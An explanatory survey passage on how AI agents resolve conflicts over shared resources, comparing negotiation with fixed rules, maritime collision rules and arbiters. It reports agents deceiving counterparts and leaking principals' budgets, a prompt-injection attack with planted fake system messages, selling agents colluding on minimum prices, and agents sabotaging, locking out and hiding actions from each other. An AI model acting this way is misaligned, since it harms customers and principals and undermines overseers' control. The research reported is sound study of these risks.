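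An opening price can also influence the result without any threat. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) describes simulated negotiations over an apartment. The seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. When both agents ran on GPT-4o and the seller opened at $2,550, they settled at $2,150. When the seller opened at $2,850, they settled at $2,400. In 32 of 50 such comparisons, the buyer's agent expressed more satisfaction with the manipulated negotiation, even though the price was higher. The reasoning model o1 was less affected, getting a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases.

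Principals can also tell an agent how patient to be. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) analyses 9,840 negotiations between agents running on nine models. The level of patience in an agent's instructions influenced who got what more than any other factor, and accounted for 90% of the variation that the analysis could explain. In Rubinstein's theory, a party's patience reflects how much it actually loses by waiting, but a principal in a hurry can tell its agent to act patiently. The best level of patience to set depends on the model and on whether the agent is buying or selling.

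Speed can decide the outcome even without a first-come rule. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors. The agents could search, question the businesses' agents, compare proposals and pay for one. They chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. A customer loses nothing by this if the proposals are equally good, but it gives businesses more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

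### False claims and planted instructions

Lying does not always help an agent in a negotiation. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over household goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of their prices once the buyer's price was high enough. The study covered five models, with 320 negotiations for each. In some negotiations, only one agent knew the other's limit, which was the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest a seller would accept.

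The better-informed agent got only 28% to 42% of the gains, although theory predicts it gets most of them. It did try to mislead the other side. For instance, one seller running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could accept as little as $1.29 but called $1.95 a "fair price". Another language model rated the conversations from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, and the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. But the uninformed agents tended to open with a more extreme price, and the informed agents moved towards it. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, which doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the goods were always worth more to the buyer.

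Training can make deception more profitable. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to earn as much as possible. Trained as a buyer, it moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gains, and trained as a seller, by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. It also became less honest in both roles, although it was rewarded only for profit, not for lying. In one version, sellers got an average price above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers lost money. When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together earned less than before.

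Agents sometimes notice when another agent is misleading them. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a GPT-5.1 agent proposed raising its own share from 27% to 93% and called the new proposal "more balanced". The other agent objected, and they agreed on a fairer deal. Anthropic tested this ability by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't warned about the lying, but it could notice contradictions between the reports. When the dishonest scout lied most often, agents running on Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet models.

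An agent may also reveal its principal's secrets. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, gave buyers' agents a budget and told them not to reveal it unless necessary. Many revealed it when the seller asked. Some sellers then raised their price to match the budget, even above the listed retail price, and the buyers accepted. An agent bidding in a second-price auction could safely tell the auctioneer its budget.

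The bluntest attack is to write instructions to the other agent. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues let dishonest businesses put false material into their descriptions:

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Fake credentials | A claim that the Michelin Guide features the restaurant |
| Fake popularity | "Join 50,000+ satisfied customers" |
| Fear | A warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants |
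| Planted instructions | Text posing as a system message that orders agents to choose this business |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these attacks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although Gemini was vulnerable to a planted message that falsely reported an emergency at competing restaurants. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted instructions often diverted all payments to the dishonest business. These models are all old now, and attackers may have better tricks than the six tested. This kind of attack can't work on a program that compares two timestamps, because the program doesn't read the agents' messages.

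### When one side has a better agent

An agent can do badly in a negotiation without anyone deceiving it. Zhu and colleagues had nine models negotiate over cars, electronics and houses. Compared with negotiations where both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, replacing the buyer's agent with one of three weaker models raised the average price by 1% to 2%, and replacing the seller's agent lowered it by 7% to 14%.

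Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar effect with real belongings. For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold things for 69 Anthropic employees, who had $100 each and could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also simulated three other versions of the market. In two of these, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

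For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than Haiku agents, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when an Opus agent was selling it and $38 when a Haiku agent was, to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

People did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. The participants were colleagues who volunteered, so a market of strangers might be harsher. A principal who doesn't notice a bad result has no reason to complain or switch agents. A fixed price or ranking would have treated both models alike.

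### Agreements at other people's expense

Agents may also negotiate too well. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a Bertrand game, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. The agents all had the same costs and each aimed to maximise its own profit, so competition should push prices down almost to cost.

The agents colluded when they had a private channel. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents could still see each other's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny. Anthropic does not give the final prices, so it is unclear how much customers would have lost.

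Some rules are open to collusion too. Strategy-proofness protects only against agents that lie independently. In the second-price auction for the machine, Bob's agent could agree to bid nothing, so that Alice's agent would pay nothing instead of 50 and the two could share the saving. Forbidding them to talk might not be enough if they meet in many auctions and can see the results, since each could tell from the prices whether the other was bidding low.

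## What happens when the rule does not fit, or there is no rule?

A fixed ranking ignores urgency, so agents have no reason to exaggerate theirs, but the ranking sometimes puts the wrong agent first. Agents that negotiate may find out which of them needs the resource more, but negotiation takes time and may end without agreement. A simple calculation shows how often a rule has to be wrong before negotiation becomes more efficient.

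### How often can a rule be wrong?

Suppose two agents want the same slot on a machine, and one would gain 10 from it and the other 2. If a priority order gives the slot to the agent that gains 2, the total gain is 8 lower than it could have been. Suppose also that negotiating always gives the slot to the agent that gains more, but the delay and messages reduce the total gain by 1 each time.

In 100 conflicts, negotiation loses 100. The rule loses 80 if it is wrong ten times and 120 if it is wrong fifteen times, so negotiation is better once misfits exceed one conflict in eight. In general, negotiation is better if the share of misfits multiplied by the loss per misfit is greater than the loss from negotiating one conflict. If one agent would gain 10 and the other 8, a misfit loses only 2, and negotiation is better only if the rule is wrong in more than half of all conflicts.

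Talks can also fail, and the cost then depends on what happens to the slot. If the priority order decides after all, a failure does harm only where the order picks the wrong agent. If nobody gets the slot, every failure loses the full 10. With *m* as the share of misfits and *f* as the share of talks that fail, negotiation pays under these conditions:

- The priority order decides after a failure: *m* > 1 ÷ (8 × (1 − *f*))
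- Nobody gets the slot after a failure: *m* > (1 + 10 × *f*) ÷ 8

| Talks that fail | Misfits needed if the priority order then decides | Misfits needed if nobody gets the slot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 13.9% | 25% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 70% | 41.7% | 100% |

If no agent gets the slot when negotiation fails, even a small failure rate makes negotiation much less attractive. In simulated negotiations with a strict time limit, pairs of GPT-5.1 agents failed to agree 68% of the time, even when they were told the remaining time at every turn. At that failure rate, for negotiation to be worthwhile, the rule would have to be wrong in 39% of conflicts if it decided who got the slot after a failed negotiation, and in 97.5% if the slot went unused.

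The table may understate the value of negotiation, because it assumes that all talks are equally likely to fail. When Alice's agent tried to buy a turn on a machine from Bob's, the two missed 44% of the worthwhile trades but kept 84% of the possible gains, since they failed to agree mainly when there was little to gain. But the calculation also assumes that negotiation finds the better use of the slot, which may not happen if agents lie about their gains.

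### When it pays to decide in advance

The calculation also leaves out the effort of making the rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares legal rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, with standards, to which a court gives content afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually take more effort to create, because someone has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards usually take more effort to use, because every driver and the court have to work out what "reasonable" means.

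A rule is worth making if the same kind of conflict comes up often. Suppose a team spends 300 on designing a priority order that is wrong in 5% of conflicts. If the team then loses an average of 0.4 per conflict, compared with 1 for negotiation, it recovers the 300 after 500 conflicts. For a kind of conflict that will happen only a few times, the team would do better to let the agents negotiate.

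Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question. A simple law can cover too much or too little. If security repairs always go first, a trivial repair may delay an important release, while a fault that destroys data has to wait because nobody labelled it a security problem. Adding exceptions reduces such errors but makes the rule harder to write and apply. In the example, a crude order that is wrong in 15% of conflicts loses an average of 1.2 per conflict, which is worse than negotiating. If exceptions reduce the errors to 5% and checking them adds 0.1 per conflict, the average loss falls to 0.5. It may therefore be better to add detail to a rule that fits badly than to replace it with negotiation.

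Negotiation resembles a legal standard in that the answer comes only after a conflict arises, but no court reviews that answer. The agents have to find it themselves while at least one of them waits.

### Giving way at sea

Ships have had fixed rules for avoiding each other since the 19th century. The current rules are set by an international convention, the Collision Regulations of 1972 (COLREGs). In *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, a UK Supreme Court judgment, Briggs and Hamblen (2021) explain how the main rules work together.

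If two ships under power are crossing and may collide, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way. It is called the give-way ship, and the other is the stand-on ship. The ships may collide if the distance between them keeps shrinking while the compass direction from one to the other stays about the same. A sailor can check this direction with a compass, so the rule works for a small motorboat without radar as well as for a tanker.

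The stand-on ship has duties too, and they change as the danger grows:

| Situation | Give-way ship | Stand-on ship |
|---|---|---|
| There is a risk of collision | Must act early and keep well clear | Must keep its course and speed |
| The give-way ship is clearly not doing enough | Must still keep clear | May take action itself |
| The give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone | Must still keep clear | Must do whatever best helps to avoid the collision |

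Holding course makes the stand-on ship predictable, so the other can steer around it. If both changed course, they might turn into each other. But Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* notes that the regulations give no ship a right of way. A captain who insists on priority until the ships collide has broken the rules.

A further clause lets a ship depart from the rules in special circumstances, if this is necessary to avoid immediate danger. Briggs and Hamblen read the clause narrowly, requiring a "stern test of necessity". It permits only a limited departure, and a captain can't use it just because another manoeuvre would be more convenient. The rules therefore still apply in many cases where they fit slightly badly, such as when a large ship has to make a detour for a small one, and exceptions are allowed only where following the rule would be disastrous.

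Even rules as old as those for preventing collisions between ships leave room for dispute. In February 2015, the container ship Ever Smart and the tanker Alexandra 1 collided outside the port of Jebel Ali. Ever Smart was leaving through a narrow channel, and Alexandra 1 was moving slowly outside it while waiting for a pilot. If the crossing rules applied, Alexandra 1 had to keep clear. But another rule requires ships in a narrow channel to keep to its starboard side, and two lower courts held that this rule applied instead. They also held that Alexandra 1's course was not steady enough for the crossing rules to apply.

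The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. The ships had approached each other on a steady bearing for 23 minutes, so there was a risk of collision whether or not the tanker's course was steady. Briggs and Hamblen wrote that one rule should override another without express wording only where this is strictly necessary. The judgment came six years after the collision, whereas software choosing between two rules needs an answer within minutes.

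### Agreements by radio

Ships can also negotiate, since most carry radios. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency advises against this in its guidance note *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022). Officers may waste time trying to reach the other ship, talk to the wrong one, misunderstand each other, or agree on something that breaks the rules. The note describes several collisions:

- In a case published in 2002, an officer in fog proposed passing port to port but meant starboard to starboard. The other ship accepted, and neither crew properly checked what the other was doing.
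- In a case published in 2006, an officer agreed to pass starboard to starboard with somebody on a different ship from the one approaching. The agreement required a turn that broke the rules.
- In 2014, a bulk carrier and a container ship collided in open sea with very little traffic around them. Their officers had agreed by radio on a manoeuvre that broke the rules. An officer who took over on one ship did not understand the language of the conversation, so he did not know what the two had agreed.

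In the 2006 case, an agreement that followed the rules would have kept the ships apart even though the officer was talking to the wrong ship. A rule that everyone knows offers some protection when communication fails. At Jebel Ali, nobody negotiated, but the tanker's captain overheard the port talking to a tug and thought they were discussing Ever Smart, so he did not turn towards the channel when he normally would have.

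These cases do not show how often radio agreements go wrong, because collision reports leave out ships that agree and pass safely. The agency also accepts that officers may sometimes use the radio this way, for instance in waters where ships take on pilots. Software could avoid some of these errors by identifying ships reliably and sending exact routes instead of spoken phrases.

### Autonomous ships and conflicting duties

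Ships without crews will have to apply the same regulations. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its first safety code for autonomous cargo ships (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, 2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary for now. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 2030, to take effect in 2032. The master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even from ashore.

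Rules written for sailors are hard to turn into software. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that many of the regulations are ambiguous, and that checking whether a program applies them reliably is still a major problem. Even a program that follows the rules can collide with another ship. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), simulated ships that followed the regulations collided in about 3% to 4% of 2,000 situations. These collisions happened when the other ship did not react as the rules require.

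The regulations also deal with ships in pairs, so a ship that meets two others may have conflicting duties. In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a ship that is being overtaken by one ship while another crosses its path from the right. It must hold its course for the overtaking ship but turn right to avoid the crossing one. The regulations put avoiding a collision first, but they do not specify which of the other duties to break.

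In the judgment, Briggs and Hamblen describe the duty to give way as almost unqualified, and would adapt the duty to hold course where it clashes with another rule. On that reading, the ship should turn right, and the overtaking ship must still keep clear. This does not help a ship that has to give way to two others and cannot give way to both.

Lercher and colleagues let the ships work out a joint plan within a legal ranking:

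1. Regulators rank the duties only as far as the law does. Avoiding collisions comes first. Giving way and holding course come below it, and neither outranks the other.
2. Each ship may add its own aims, such as a short route, below all the legal duties. It may also rank duties that the law leaves unranked.
3. Each ship lists the joint plans that it considers stable, meaning that no ship would do better by changing only its own path. It uses its own aims for itself and the legal ranking for the others.
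4. The ships exchange their lists. From the plans that appear on every list, they choose the one that complies best with the law overall.

No ship has to reveal its aims. A plan that appears on every ship's list is stable for all of them, because each ship has checked its own part against its real aims. Private aims can only shorten the list of stable plans, so they never make an unlawful plan acceptable. In one encounter, where three ships approached each other in a triangle, the law alone allowed 102 stable plans, and 17 were left once the ships considered their own routes.

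In a version that uses fewer messages, the ships pass a single plan around, and each replaces its own path with the one that is best for it, until no ship makes a change. For one encounter between four ships, this took about 17 messages on average instead of 271. But the ships may settle on a plan that complies less well with the law, and in general they are not guaranteed to settle on one.

Lercher and colleagues simulated seven encounters between two, three or four ships. No ships collided, but in five encounters at least one ship broke a lesser rule. In the triangle encounter, each of the three ships had to give way to one ship and hold its course for the other, and all three turned to starboard. A check of the plans classified every breach as forced, meaning that the ship could not have changed its own path to comply better with the broken rule without doing worse on another duty that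 either ranks above that rule or has no legal ranking relative to it. A breach can therefore count as forced even if the ship could have obeyed the rule by neglecting another. If regulators ranked more of the duties, fewer breaches would count as forced.

The check can also identify a ship that ignores the law. In four further simulations, one ship always went straight for its goal at full speed, and the check identified it in three of them. In the fourth, the ship was supposed to hold its course anyway, so it had done nothing unlawful.

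All this was simulated, and each ship committed to a whole route before the encounter began. A breach counted as forced might be avoidable if the ships had more routes to choose from. The program also tried every combination of routes, up to 164,934 for four ships, and the total grows exponentially with the number of ships.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

A ship that gives way at sea can usually still reach its port. But some agents have tasks that cannot all succeed, whatever order they are done in. Anthropic had seen such a conflict in real use and recreated it in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which three agents had to rewrite the same program in different languages.

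Three copies of one model each worked on its own virtual computer. A fourth computer ran the program, the Python backend of an application. The target languages included Rust, Go and TypeScript. The agents started out unaware of each other, and nothing determined whose version should win. Anthropic observed the agents over four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

The agents saw their work disappear, and every model they ran on quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing it on purpose. They began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. They stopped each other's programs, blocked each other's access and disguised what they were doing, and the sabotage became more aggressive over time. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

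| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shuts the others out of the shared computer |
| Passivity | All agents but one give up |
| Truce | All agents agree on a solution, for example to stop work |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going on at the end |

The results differed greatly between models:

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled |
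| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Sonnet 5 | Second-highest share of truces |
| Mythos 5 | 98% truces |

Truces usually began when agents realised that the others were following instructions too and were not hostile. They removed their harmful code, explained the conflict in writing and asked for a human to decide. Some apologised. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity", and admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

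The 98% for Mythos 5 measures only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. A Mythos Preview agent that considered a lockout called it "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against the risk that the fight might never end and leave the program unusable. On a real server, even a temporary lockout could interrupt a service that people depend on.

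Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more restrained, and can also take forceful action faster. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on LessWrong, supports this by noting that Sonnet 5 came second to Mythos 5, and by comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much stronger in another Anthropic experiment, where a team of its agents found 266 software vulnerabilities and a team of Opus 4.8 agents found 41.

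Restraint still improved overall, since the oldest models did worst and one of the newest did best. The comparison can't separate capability from other differences in how Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic suspects that the results depend partly on whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. All three agents in each episode also ran on the same model, so the experiment did not test mixed groups. An agent that offers a truce may reach one more easily with its own copies than with agents from another company.

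### What a lock would have solved

A lock on the program would have prevented the collisions. An agent whose claim was refused could also have learned that another agent was at work, and so would have had less reason to suspect an attack. But the agents had enough control over the shared computer to shut each other out, so one of them might also have removed the lock. To prevent that, something outside the agents' control would have to enforce it.

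The lock would not have determined which language the program should end up in. Suppose the Rust agent claims the program first, replaces the Python version and releases the lock. The Go agent then replaces the Rust version, and the TypeScript agent replaces the Go version. No agent has interfered with another's unfinished work, and each can report success, but only the TypeScript user has what they asked for. A different order of claims would have left the program in Rust or Go, and all these results are serialisable. If an agent checked later and found its version gone, it could claim the lock again and start another round of rewriting.

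A lock that the winner never releases would stop this, but then the fastest agent would choose the language. The rigidity calculation does not help either, because it requires estimates of how much each user would gain from each language, and the agents had only their instructions. A user who wants Go because the whole company uses it may have a better reason than one who wants Rust for its speed, but neither reason was part of the task.

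Negotiation ended the fighting but did not answer this question. When Mythos 5 agents held a contest for the fastest version, they replaced a disagreement between three users with a test that none of them had chosen. If agents instead agree to stop and ask a human, they leave the decision to someone who may have the authority to make it, but nobody gets a new version until that person answers.

People could have settled this beforehand with a simple rule that each program has an owner and only the owner may order a change of language. Two of the agents would then have had to refuse their tasks at the start. Such a rule is easy to set up inside one company, where a manager can name the owner. If the three users belonged to different organisations, they would first have to agree on who owns the program.

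## Can a fixed rule and negotiation be combined?

Naming an owner for each program need not end the matter. A user who wants the program in Go can still offer the owner something in return, and everyone knows whom to ask and what happens if the owner refuses. Rules and negotiation can share the work in at least four ways. (CoAgent's ranking with self-repair and Cursor's planners and workers are other mixtures.)

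| Combination | What people fix beforehand | What remains open | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits with bargaining inside them | Which actions no agent may take | Agents choose among the rest | The limits omit something important or leave no acceptable deal |
| Deadline with a fallback | How long agents may talk and what happens afterwards | Agents can agree on anything in the meantime | The side that likes the fallback waits for it |
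| Tradable default | Who holds what at the start | Agents may exchange it | Good trades fall through, or agents claim things only to sell them |
| Arbiter on call | Who rules on disputes | Agents settle what they can, and the arbiter settles the rest | Nobody reports the conflict, or one side talks the arbiter round |

### Limits that no agent can bargain away

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *xTRUCE*, built such limits into software for mobile networks, where agents from different vendors may control the same radio cells. One agent may want faster connections and another lower energy use. The agents cannot change any settings themselves. They submit targets, and a program works out the settings under three layers of constraints:

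1. Physical limits, such as a cell's maximum transmission power.
2. The operator's rules, such as a minimum data rate for certain protected users.
3. The agents' targets.

The program may relax only the third layer. If it cannot meet all the targets, it first minimizes the shortfall on the operator's top-priority targets, then does the same for the next priority. Each agent receives a report of how far it missed its targets and which limits prevented it from meeting them. It can then submit a more realistic proposal, so the agents negotiate with the program rather than with each other.

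In simulations with more and more corrupted proposals, the program never broke a limit from the first two layers, though those limits protect only what their designers thought to include. Carrying out the agents' demands unchanged broke a physical limit in at least 85% of decisions. A simpler program that trimmed the demands to fit the physical limits still left at least one protected user below the guaranteed rate in 65% to 92% of decisions.

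Xia, Hu and colleagues also tested the reports on two agents that started with impossible targets and had 16 rounds to revise them:

| Feedback | Rounds in which the ChatGPT-5.6 agent missed its target | Rounds in which the Claude Sonnet 5 agent missed its target |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 24% | 29% |
| Only whether it met the target | 79% | 82% |
| None | 99% | 96% |

An agent can meet its target by asking for less, so these figures show that the agents learned what was possible, but not that they got better service. A deal within the limits can also harm people who aren't part of the negotiation, as when Anthropic's selling agents agreed on minimum prices.

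### A deadline and a fallback

In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 negotiated over the diesel generators and batteries of a simulated power network. One agent's goal was to keep costs down by running the generators and discharging the batteries, while the other's was to build up reserves by saving fuel and charging the batteries.

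In one version, a coded procedure ran the negotiation for up to ten rounds. In each round, the program calculated a weighted average of the two proposals, and the agents decided how far to move towards it. An agent's weight was its first proposal's distance from the previous average divided by its current proposal's distance from that average. An agent that had started 10 units away and was now 5 away had a weight of 2, while one that had moved only from 10 to 8 units away had a weight of 1.25. If the agents had not agreed after ten rounds, the last average became the decision.

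In one run, the reserve agent refused to let the batteries switch from charging to discharging. It lowered its own flexibility from 0.3 in the early rounds to 0.02 by the tenth, so the talks ended without agreement and the fallback applied. The agent may have been defending its goal, but an agent that understood the fallback could stall on purpose. The weights discourage this somewhat, because a stubborn agent has less influence on the average. A fallback that ignores the agents' proposals, such as a priority order, gives agents nothing to gain from last-minute posturing, but the agent at the top of the order has little reason to negotiate.

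Some systems need a fallback because they cannot wait. When Xia, Hu and colleagues tested their program on real radio equipment, it had to choose settings every tenth of a second. Its calculation was late in 10.7% of 540 decisions, and it then used settings it had already checked, which were safe but not necessarily the best available. The program also never waits for a language model to answer, and works with the latest proposals that are still valid.

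### How the fallback shapes the deal

A fixed fallback serves as the disagreement point in the agents' negotiation. Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents can carry out a joint plan worth 14 units and divide that value however they like, for example by paying each other in credits. If they don't agree, a fixed rule applies. The Nash bargaining solution gives each agent what it would get under the rule plus half of what the joint plan adds:

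| | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent gets without a deal | 8 | 2 |
| Bob's agent gets without a deal | 1 | 5 |
| The joint plan adds | 14 − 9 = 5 | 14 − 7 = 7 |
| Alice's agent gets with a deal | 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 | 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 |
| Bob's agent gets with a deal | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 5 + 3.5 = 8.5 |

Replacing the first rule with the second moves 5 of the 14 units from Alice's agent to Bob's, although neither rule takes effect. Bob therefore has a reason to argue for the second rule, even though it wastes more if the talks fail. People still have to argue over which rule to have, even when their agents can negotiate.

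The total is 14 under both rules. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes the same point about businesses that harm their neighbours, such as a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. If bargaining costs nothing, the two will agree on whatever arrangement produces the most value, whether or not the rancher has to pay for the damage. The law must still determine who is liable, because otherwise neither side knows what it has to buy from the other.

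According to Medema (2020), if the parties are rational and transactions cost nothing, the outcome is efficient no matter who holds the rights at first. If two further conditions hold, the parties also end up using the resources in the same way whoever starts with the rights. Roughly, an extra unit of money must be worth the same to a party however much money it has, and each party must have enough money to pay what a right is worth to it.

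Bargaining usually uses resources. If reaching a deal used up 6 units in total, Alice's and Bob's agents would not negotiate under the first rule, because the joint plan adds only 5, and their total would stay at 9. Under the second rule they would negotiate and end up with 14 − 6 = 8, which is less than under the first. It is therefore still worth choosing a default that works reasonably well without a deal.

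Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but also to create new obstacles, such as congestion and prices that are hard to compare. They leave the overall effect open. Lower communication costs would not stop agents from losing good deals by hiding what things are worth to them, which is the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

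*The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) points out that rights must also be clear. If an agent forgets to release its lock on a file, other agents can't tell whether the file still has an owner to buy it from. If agents acquire rights by claiming files first, being able to sell those rights gives them another reason to claim files they don't need.

### Do agents make good trades?

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests trading in a board game. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. An agent scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise.

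In the main version, agents could not hand over chips immediately, but could promise chips for some of each other's later moves. Across six models, agents did not keep 32% of these promises, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B. Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. With one type of contract, code transferred the promised chips automatically, and an agent that could not supply them scored zero. With another, a language model read the negotiation at every turn and judged whether the contract covered the move.

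On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both agents reached the goal this often:

| Arrangement | Both agents finished |
|---|---|
| Contract enforced by code | 79% |
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract interpreted by a language model | 46% |

Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, so bad rulings do not explain the low figure for the interpreted contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four payments the agents needed, and the agents had to arrange the rest during the game. Those with a coded contract accepted 1.4 further arrangements per game, compared with only 0.7 for those with an interpreted one. The agents with interpreted contracts often cited the contract when refusing more trades, although it did not cover all the payments they needed.

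On other boards, one agent could finish alone and the other needed help. Coded contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger agent's, although in theory the stronger agent should use its better fallback to demand something in return. The stronger agents did better when the contract was about points instead of squares. When they made take-it-or-leave-it offers, they came out ahead by 7.4 points on average.

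*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also found that language models, including several versions of GPT-4.1, made little use of a strong position. They tended to concede more when they had a good alternative and less when they had a poor one. The calculation with 14 units therefore describes capable bargainers, and these older models often bargained less well. As models improve, the choice of fallback may matter more.

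### An arbiter on call

Agents can also settle most matters themselves and call an arbiter when they disagree. Amazon's cloud division recommends this in AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*. The arbiter acts only when an agent asks it to, and applies policies that people can change without reinstalling it:

- If agents want the same resource, a priority order applies.
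- If they reach contradictory decisions, the arbiter compares confidence scores.
- If an action breaks a constraint, the arbiter follows instructions for undoing it.

Disputes that the arbiter can't resolve go to a person. AWS warns against sending every interaction through the arbiter because that would slow everything down. AWS is a vendor advising on the use of its own products, and it gives no measurements. An arbiter that acts only on request can't resolve conflicts that no agent notices. When two agents contradict each other, one might win by overstating its confidence.

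Some evidence supports intervening selectively. In a simulated mobile network, the coded method in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) made 30% fewer decisions than a fixed priority order, and network performance improved.

Direct comparisons between a language-model arbiter and a coded rule are scarce. Poudel and colleagues come closest, because they also tested direct bargaining and a version in which a language model mediated. They ran 20 trials and scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible result for that agent:

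| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Language-model mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Coded procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Simple average of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The coded procedure was clearly better for the cost agent, and the mediator was somewhat better for the reserve agent. Direct bargaining had the highest total, but its results varied most between trials, and Poudel and colleagues judged its compromises less even. All the trials covered the same hour of one simulated day. The mediator also followed a weighted-average method much like the coded one, so the comparison is weak evidence about arbiters that rely on their own judgement.

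Coded arbiters are not neutral either. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) points out that the choice of rule can change which agents get access and how much they achieve, even if their intentions stay the same. For example, processing requests in the order the models respond favours fast models. Rejecting all clashing requests removes this advantage but may prevent useful work.

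### Why a language model can be talked round

Unlike a program that compares timestamps, a language-model arbiter reads the agents' arguments, because they may contain relevant facts, such as a deadline. But the arguments mix these facts with rhetoric, which may also affect its ruling.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in every case, so none had an obviously right answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 configurations of these and other models acted as judge. Each advocate model argued randomly chosen sides, so each should have won about half the time if only the case mattered.

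The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the gap between the advocates was largest, the stronger one won between 63% and 90% of the time. Some of this effect may be desirable, because a good arbiter should listen to good arguments. Giving advocates the arguments from the real case helped them slightly, which suggests that the content of their arguments had some effect. But a principal with a better model would still win more disputes, just as Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents in Anthropic's market.

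It is harder to justify letting the order of the arguments affect a ruling. Reversing the order changed the ruling in 11% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. An arbiter could rule twice, once in each order, and escalate to a human if the rulings differ. This would catch rulings that change with the order, but not those that depend on which side has the better advocate.

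Appeals are risky too. Suttle and Lillis had models decide a case without any arguments, then gave them an argument for the losing side. When its first ruling was in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed it in 55% or 66% of cases, depending on how much it could reason. When it saw the argument without that ruling, it reached the opposite conclusion in only 11% or 18% of cases. GPT-5.1 rarely reached the opposite conclusion in either situation.

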